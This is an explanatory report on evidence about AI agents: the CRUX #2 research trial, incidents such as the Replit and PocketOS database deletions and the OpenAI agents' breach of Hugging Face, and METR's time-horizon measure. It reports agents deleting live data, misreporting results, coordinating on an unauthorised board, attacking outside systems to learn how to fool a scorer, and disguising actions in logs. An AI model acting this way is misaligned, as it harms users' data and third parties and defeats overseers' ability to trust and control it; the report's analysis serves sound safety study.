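The second CRUX trial tested whether agents can do AI research by themselves, as many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume they soon will. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two usual tests are inadequate. In a benchmark, an agent has to improve a fixed score, so benchmarks don't test whether it can choose what to investigate or recognise that an approach has failed. Submitting AI-written papers to a conference does test these abilities, but a developer can submit many and publicise only the acceptances. Conference decisions are also partly luck. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

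The team instead devised what it calls a shadow evaluation. An agent tries to answer the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors then grade its work as they would a conference submission.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about a warning system for models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. The system had to raise an alarm when a change in the data made the model less accurate, and ignore harmless changes.

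Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for renting processors, and full use of a computer and the web. It could start helper agents, get a mock conference review from one of them, and send drafts to three outside AI review tools. The agents originally had five days. Both finished early with drafts that their own reviewer rated a "weak reject", so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also fixed a software bug and asked the agents to rewrite the drafts, which were unreadable.

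The authors still rejected both papers. The one on personality traits scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the one on the warning system scored 1, a "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". The agent that produced the second had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

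The agents did much better at engineering. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The team found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to its own. The agents also seem to have been honest. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case, and it dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

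From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the research went wrong after that promising start:

- Poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. Across 15 rounds of revision, the mock reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment.
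- Failure to start again. The warning-system agent tried and dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the run on a paper arguing that the task was impossible.
- Poor awareness of time and money. Neither agent spent even half of its model credits. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
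- Drifting from instructions. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the warning-system task with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex as the scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a dataset with real rather than artificial changes, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no original contribution.

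### Was the verdict fair?

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they might have marked down an approach simply because it differed from theirs. They also co-wrote the study they were grading for, and one member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, had co-written the warning-system paper. Some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and say they would welcome collaborators who disagree with them.

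Bias probably doesn't explain the scores. The papers broke the page limit regardless of who read them, and the agents' own mock reviewer, which had no rival paper to defend, made many of the same criticisms. But the mock reviewer's agreement is limited evidence, because it never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too. One of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts. A better check would be for independent experts to review the agents' papers and the human ones without knowing which was which.

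A reader of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary of the trial, raised a different objection, that budgeting time, remembering goals and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. This is a real concern because the bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the warning-system run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The warning-system run scored lower, but two runs on different questions can't show whether the restarts were the cause. The repeat in Codex is better evidence that a different scaffold would not have made the research succeed, although the team put less work into preparing that one.

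The trial also had no human comparison under the same conditions. The original papers took months and used far more computing power. An experienced researcher with six days might also have fallen short of NeurIPS, but probably would not have argued after 14 hours that the task was impossible, as an agent did. The scores therefore show that these agents could not replace the original research project, but are less informative about how they compare with a researcher working under the same limits.

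### Newer agents

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with more papers and stronger models. Opus 4.8 is already a poor guide to what the newest models can do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, such as analysing data and running simulations. Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, according to their developers.

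Agents now also beat human experts on many research problems where they can measure their progress with a score. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined the field's existing methods.

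Agents did much worse on research that was more like CRUX #2. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The agents in CRUX #2 reported their work much more honestly, perhaps partly because the main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers.

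Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested for originality without relying on a reviewer's taste. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covered a single technique, but it makes it less likely that biased reviewers alone explain the CRUX #2 result. In October 2026, agents still seemed much better at improving a known method than at finding a new one.

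### Limits of the method

Open-world evaluations are too expensive to repeat often, so their samples are tiny. CRUX #2 had two failures in two attempts, which alone is compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. But the reviews show that neither paper came close to succeeding, since they scored 1 and 2 out of 6. Close reading can partly make up for a small sample, but it can't show how often an agent would do better on another question.

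These trials also can't rank models. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, and the tasks vary between trials. An agent with Opus 4.6 published an app, while one with the newer Opus 4.8 failed to write a good paper, because research was the harder task. Repeating a trial later would not give a clean comparison either, since the web changes. For example, the CRUX #1 logs are now public, so a future agent with the same assignment could look up how an earlier one did it.

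Log analysis is incomplete as well. The CRUX #2 team spent over a hundred hours on its logs, according to AI as Normal Technology, and still couldn't agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had fixated on their early conclusions. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute meant to make such reading more systematic. The software puts everything that happened in a run on one timeline and has an AI model label each step. The researchers applied it to a CRUX run on the warning-system question, in which the agents had produced 13 million tokens.

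The software labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Writing and self-review took up about three quarters of the tokens. These figures fit the conclusion that the agent had few new ideas, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that the software gave each output only one main label, so it may have missed ideas that came up during other work.

Pilditch and colleagues also counted 57 messages from the human operator, many of them about permissions and access. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions for their main runs. The counts may differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues describe help with credentials and set-up separately. The two papers may also describe different runs, since one names the model as Opus 4.7 and the other as Opus 4.8, and they count 46 and 36 references in the agent's paper. It can therefore be unclear how independently an agent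 worked, even in one of the best-documented trials.

An AI model that reads logs can make mistakes of its own. Pilditch and colleagues had Opus 4.7 label every output five times, and all five labels agreed in about 82% of cases. The labels are fairly consistent, but a model can make the same mistake five times. To find out how often the labels are right, experts would have to read and label the run themselves, which is the slow work the software is supposed to replace.

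## Publicised failures and incidents

Unlike planned trials, which evaluators decide in advance to publish, incidents become public only if somebody notices them and chooses to speak. An incident can show a lack of capability, as when an agent deletes the database it is working on, or the ability to do something difficult that nobody wanted, such as breaking into another company's computers. News reports tend to treat both kinds as cases of AI gone wrong.

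### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit in what NDTV described as a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his production database, the live copy that holds an application's real data. It then told him that restoring an earlier version was impossible, which turned out to be false.

Lemkin and Replit both confirm the deletion. LatestLY reproduced Lemkin's posts and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. So the agent was doing development work, where mistakes should be harmless, but had permission to change live data. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, according to Fortune (2025), and started work on a mode in which the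 agent can only plan.

A much newer model made a similar mistake in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Jer Crane, who runs the company, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted its production database and backups with a single command. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent had run into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which allowed more than PocketOS had realised.

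The hosting company, Railway, stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and didn't ask for confirmation before deleting both. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasised these surrounding systems more than the model's decision. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, after an outage that Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports lasted 30 hours.

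Crane wrote in the subtitle that the agent "confessed in writing", but The Verge advised caution about details that came from the chatbot itself. A model asked to explain a past action will write something plausible whether or not it is true. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether Lemkin could recover the data.

The two deletions are evidence of poor judgement combined with broad permissions. They took no skill, since a far simpler program could have sent the same commands. A better model might make such mistakes less often, but removing an agent's access to live data would prevent them.

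Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email, and it started deleting her inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suggests that the inbox was too large for the agent. The scaffold had to compress the session record to keep going and apparently lost her instruction in the process.

### The attack on Hugging Face

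In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

No human told these agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas ChaosGPT's user had asked for everything sinister that it planned. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task. Many of the tasks were probably impossible under that rule. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

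The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The attack didn't help them, because the scorer OpenAI used didn't check how they had found an answer.

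Early reports greatly understated the number of agents. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. By 1 August, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* referred to "two of its autonomous agents". This probably confuses models with agents, since one model can run as thousands of agents at once. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside reviewers, later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she too had assumed from OpenAI's first post that only a few agents were involved.

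The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report did not give a number, but the company said the reviewers' figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The 700 attacking agents influenced one another, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent took part. But 533 agents were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and over 90% of those joined in. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face therefore depended heavily on whether it found the board. Some agents found it and refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

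### A six-day review

The outside review is the best public evidence of what the agents did and why, but it was brief. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk work at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data.

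On the first two visits, the reviewers had records of about 285 runs, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The third visit brought the total to about 1,300. To see what was missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the run that produced each one. They estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the figure of 700 is probably close.

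The reviewers' account of the agents' motives is less certain. The three of them couldn't read all the material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the agents' perspective, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Some of the records were also false, because in about 7% of the runs an agent had disguised some of its actions. The reviewers found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but subtler uses would have been harder to spot.

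OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could investigate. The period they could examine ended on 13 July, although agents remained active in OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The seven agreed questions included which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The reviewers also had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test whether it would behave the same way again.

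### Missing denominators

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that OpenAI's disclosure and a similar one from Anthropic nine days later did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Estimating how common such behaviour is would require the total number of uses, which incident reports rarely include. Lemkin's and Crane's accounts, for example, can't show how many other people gave an agent access to live data and lost nothing.

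Anthropic's disclosure is an exception. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of them. That averages about one run in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single test, in which the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. The rate was probably far higher than average in that test and close to zero in most of the others.

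The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. That rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Of these, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the two companies by this list would mostly measure how much each one publishes. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests. METR had found over 100 instances of cheating and included only the ones it considered most interesting.

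METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept quiet or never caught. Companies do overlook some incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company didn't look for such cases until late July, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. A company may therefore have reported no incidents because its agents are safer or because it has not looked for any.

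Companies can also benefit from disclosing an incident that makes their models look powerful. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". If companies treat disclosure as publicity, an impressive break-in is more likely to become public than an embarrassing deletion that did as much damage. Mandatory reporting laws could reduce this bias, but only for incidents that companies detect.

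### What unusual conditions rule out

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block hacking, or the monitoring and standing instructions it uses in its products. Some agents had reasoning budgets "far beyond those available for OpenAI's external products", according to the company's report, as quoted by Forlini. Few customers would give an agent an impossible hacking task and several days to work on it, so the incident is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

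OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure. ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. How reassuring this is depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If 2% of runs had led to an attack, for example, a hundredfold reduction would still leave an attack in one of every 5,000 runs.

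The unusual conditions are a much weaker objection to conclusions about capability, because turning off a filter lets an agent use skills it already has but does not give it new ones. The incident therefore shows that by July 2026, agents could at least break into a real company's production systems without a human directing them. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the evidence does not come only from OpenAI, which might have wanted its models to look formidable. The agents' full capability may be greater, since they were trying to fool a scorer rather than do as much damage as possible.

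This lower bound, like the one from the Navier–Stokes proof, applies to a large group of agents with a generous budget. Wijk and colleagues believe that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have matched some of the group's achievements, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which a single agent could not have done without ending its own attempt.

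The harm an incident causes is separate from the ability it demonstrates. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, agents used basic techniques to reach a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. The case therefore establishes a much lower minimum level of ability than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had also told its agents that they had no internet access, although they did, so for much of the time they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The newest of the three models involved stopped after identifying its target as real, while the oldest carried on. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but warns against drawing firm conclusions, because the models faced different situations.

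### The search for causes

Whether agents will do something similar in ordinary use depends partly on why they did it under test. OpenAI explains this by saying that training had rewarded some increasingly elaborate forms of cheating. It also believes agents learned to collaborate on tasks where this was allowed, then did so where it wasn't. This explanation fits the rising rates of both behaviours that OpenAI found in its training records, but the outside reviewers did not check it.

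METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, METR says these researchers should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they could also train a new model without parts of that data to see whether it still misbehaves. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

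OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR later reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour and had found several previously unknown weaknesses.

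## The time-horizon measure of agent capability

Trials and incidents can't show how quickly agents are improving, because each one involves a different job under different conditions. METR tries to solve this by giving successive models a common set of tasks and reporting each model's time horizon. This is usually the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart of these horizons to suggest that AI could soon replace many office workers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the chart also helped to inspire campaigns to slow AI development.

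The method depends on early results in which models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

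*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. In early 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to about 30 hours.

METR then hires professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Several people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing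 for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Timings were scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff test AI agents. They choose a scaffold for each model using a small separate set of tasks, then run the agent six independent times on every task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and change the scores where necessary.

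Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from a task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives a probability of success of one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

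Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon (h) of 27 hours and a slope (b) of 0.6, a value invented for this example. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 27 hours, or about 5.4 hours. The same curve predicts success on about 95% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 35% at 54-hour tasks. If the slope were 1, the 80% horizon would be 10.3 hours, with the 50% horizon still at 27. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

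### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, at about 50 minutes. They also found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's estimates with the enlarged task set show how quickly they grew over the rest of that year:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
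| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 min to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR later found a mistake in its curve-fitting, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by March 2026. METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

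METR published an update with new, harder tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. As a rough check, going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison can't be exact.

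In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) rounded a 50% time horizon of 27 hours up to a working week. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, and a 50% horizon means that the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

### Tasks that need judgment

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers software can check. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can grade each attempt immediately. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

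METR therefore added AI research tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

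The complete failure at designing tests is striking, but the designs were judged by one organisation's staff, and the result would mean less if they also rejected most designs by human colleagues. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because the task has a human comparison, though grading arguments is quite different from doing AI research. Both results fit the second CRUX trial, in which agents ran experiments competently but judged poorly which ones were worth running. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

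### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without doing anything difficult. The one that published an iPhone app ran for ten days but spent nearly all of that time waiting for Apple.

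Short tasks do not add up to a long time horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new problem.

The 50% in the definition is the agent's success rate on tasks of a given length, not the share of a job that AI can do. METR timed people who were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need far less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and measurable results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

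Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, described further limits in a post for METR (2026). Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

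An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's results, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had varying results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if each run's outcome had depended only on the model and the task's length.

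This consistency makes agents more dependable than the 50% suggests, if the user knows which tasks they can do. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. That length was on average about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be nearly seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the slope were the invented 0.6.

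Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some fields, human time may not be the right scale. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether the models would succeed. Kwa says he doesn't know why. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons in AI companies' own research work are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

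### How precise the horizons are

METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs, then refitting the curve, many times over. The intervals are wide, and Kwa asks readers to take them seriously. Before METR enlarged the task set, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. A horizon 20% above the previous record is therefore not a good reason to treat a new model as a breakthrough.

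In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. He found that the fitted curve is surprisingly sensitive to very easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on these, so occasional failures make its slope shallower, and it then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

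Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered even more. Leaving out the small share of tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model might have seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Barry suspects that the model was simply good at a handful of optimisation tasks.

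The human timings are another source of uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. These errors tend to inflate the strongest models' horizons, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

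### What the reanalyses found

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

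The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both tenfold gains as equal steps. The new curves also better predicted results that Nguyen and Fithian had not used to fit them.

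This is a serious problem for comparisons among models of GPT-4's generation, but a minor one for later models, for which the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on its tasks well even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't address whether those tasks represent real software work.

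*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) focused on the human timings and included uncertainty that METR's main analysis leaves out, such as that from the small number of people who attempted each task. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

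The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because it depends only on their ratios. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice too high, but the ratios would not change. An error of 2.3 times amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. That is a fairly small error for someone asking when agents will reach a certain level, but it matters much more to someone deciding whether to give an agent an eight-hour job today.

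The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses and which years it counts. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the enlarged set. For models released from 2024 onwards, it was 89 days with the enlarged set.

An error that grows with task length could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish faster and make the tasks look too short. Kwa replies that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even errors related to length shouldn't affect the doubling time much. But he passes on a colleague's concern that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no human timings. That concern is hard to dismiss until METR times more people on long tasks, which is expensive.

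### Beyond the data

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although the formula gives one of about eight minutes for the agent with a 27-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

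Even the 80% horizon is partly an extrapolation, because METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Moss (2026) argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten, far more than Barry found. The two estimates differ largely because Moss distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random, which might be unusually hard.

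In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used the curve to suggest that an agent might face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, which would give the agent a half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 8.7 hours. Ord later concluded from other curves that the risk declines as a task goes on, which would make agents more likely to complete very long tasks than a constant risk implies.

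Zhao proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose the agent faces a high constant risk of failure on half the tasks and a low constant risk on the rest. As tasks get longer, its success rate falls quickly at first, because it soon fails nearly all the risky tasks, and then slowly, because almost all the remaining successes are on the safer ones. The overall risk appears to decline even though the risk within each task stays constant.

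Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this idea to METR's original data and found evidence against a constant or declining average risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. With the enlarged task set, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

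Moss fitted four different trends to METR's data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that horizons would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. Growing from 27 hours to 167 requires 2.6 doublings, which would take less than ten months at the latest rate.

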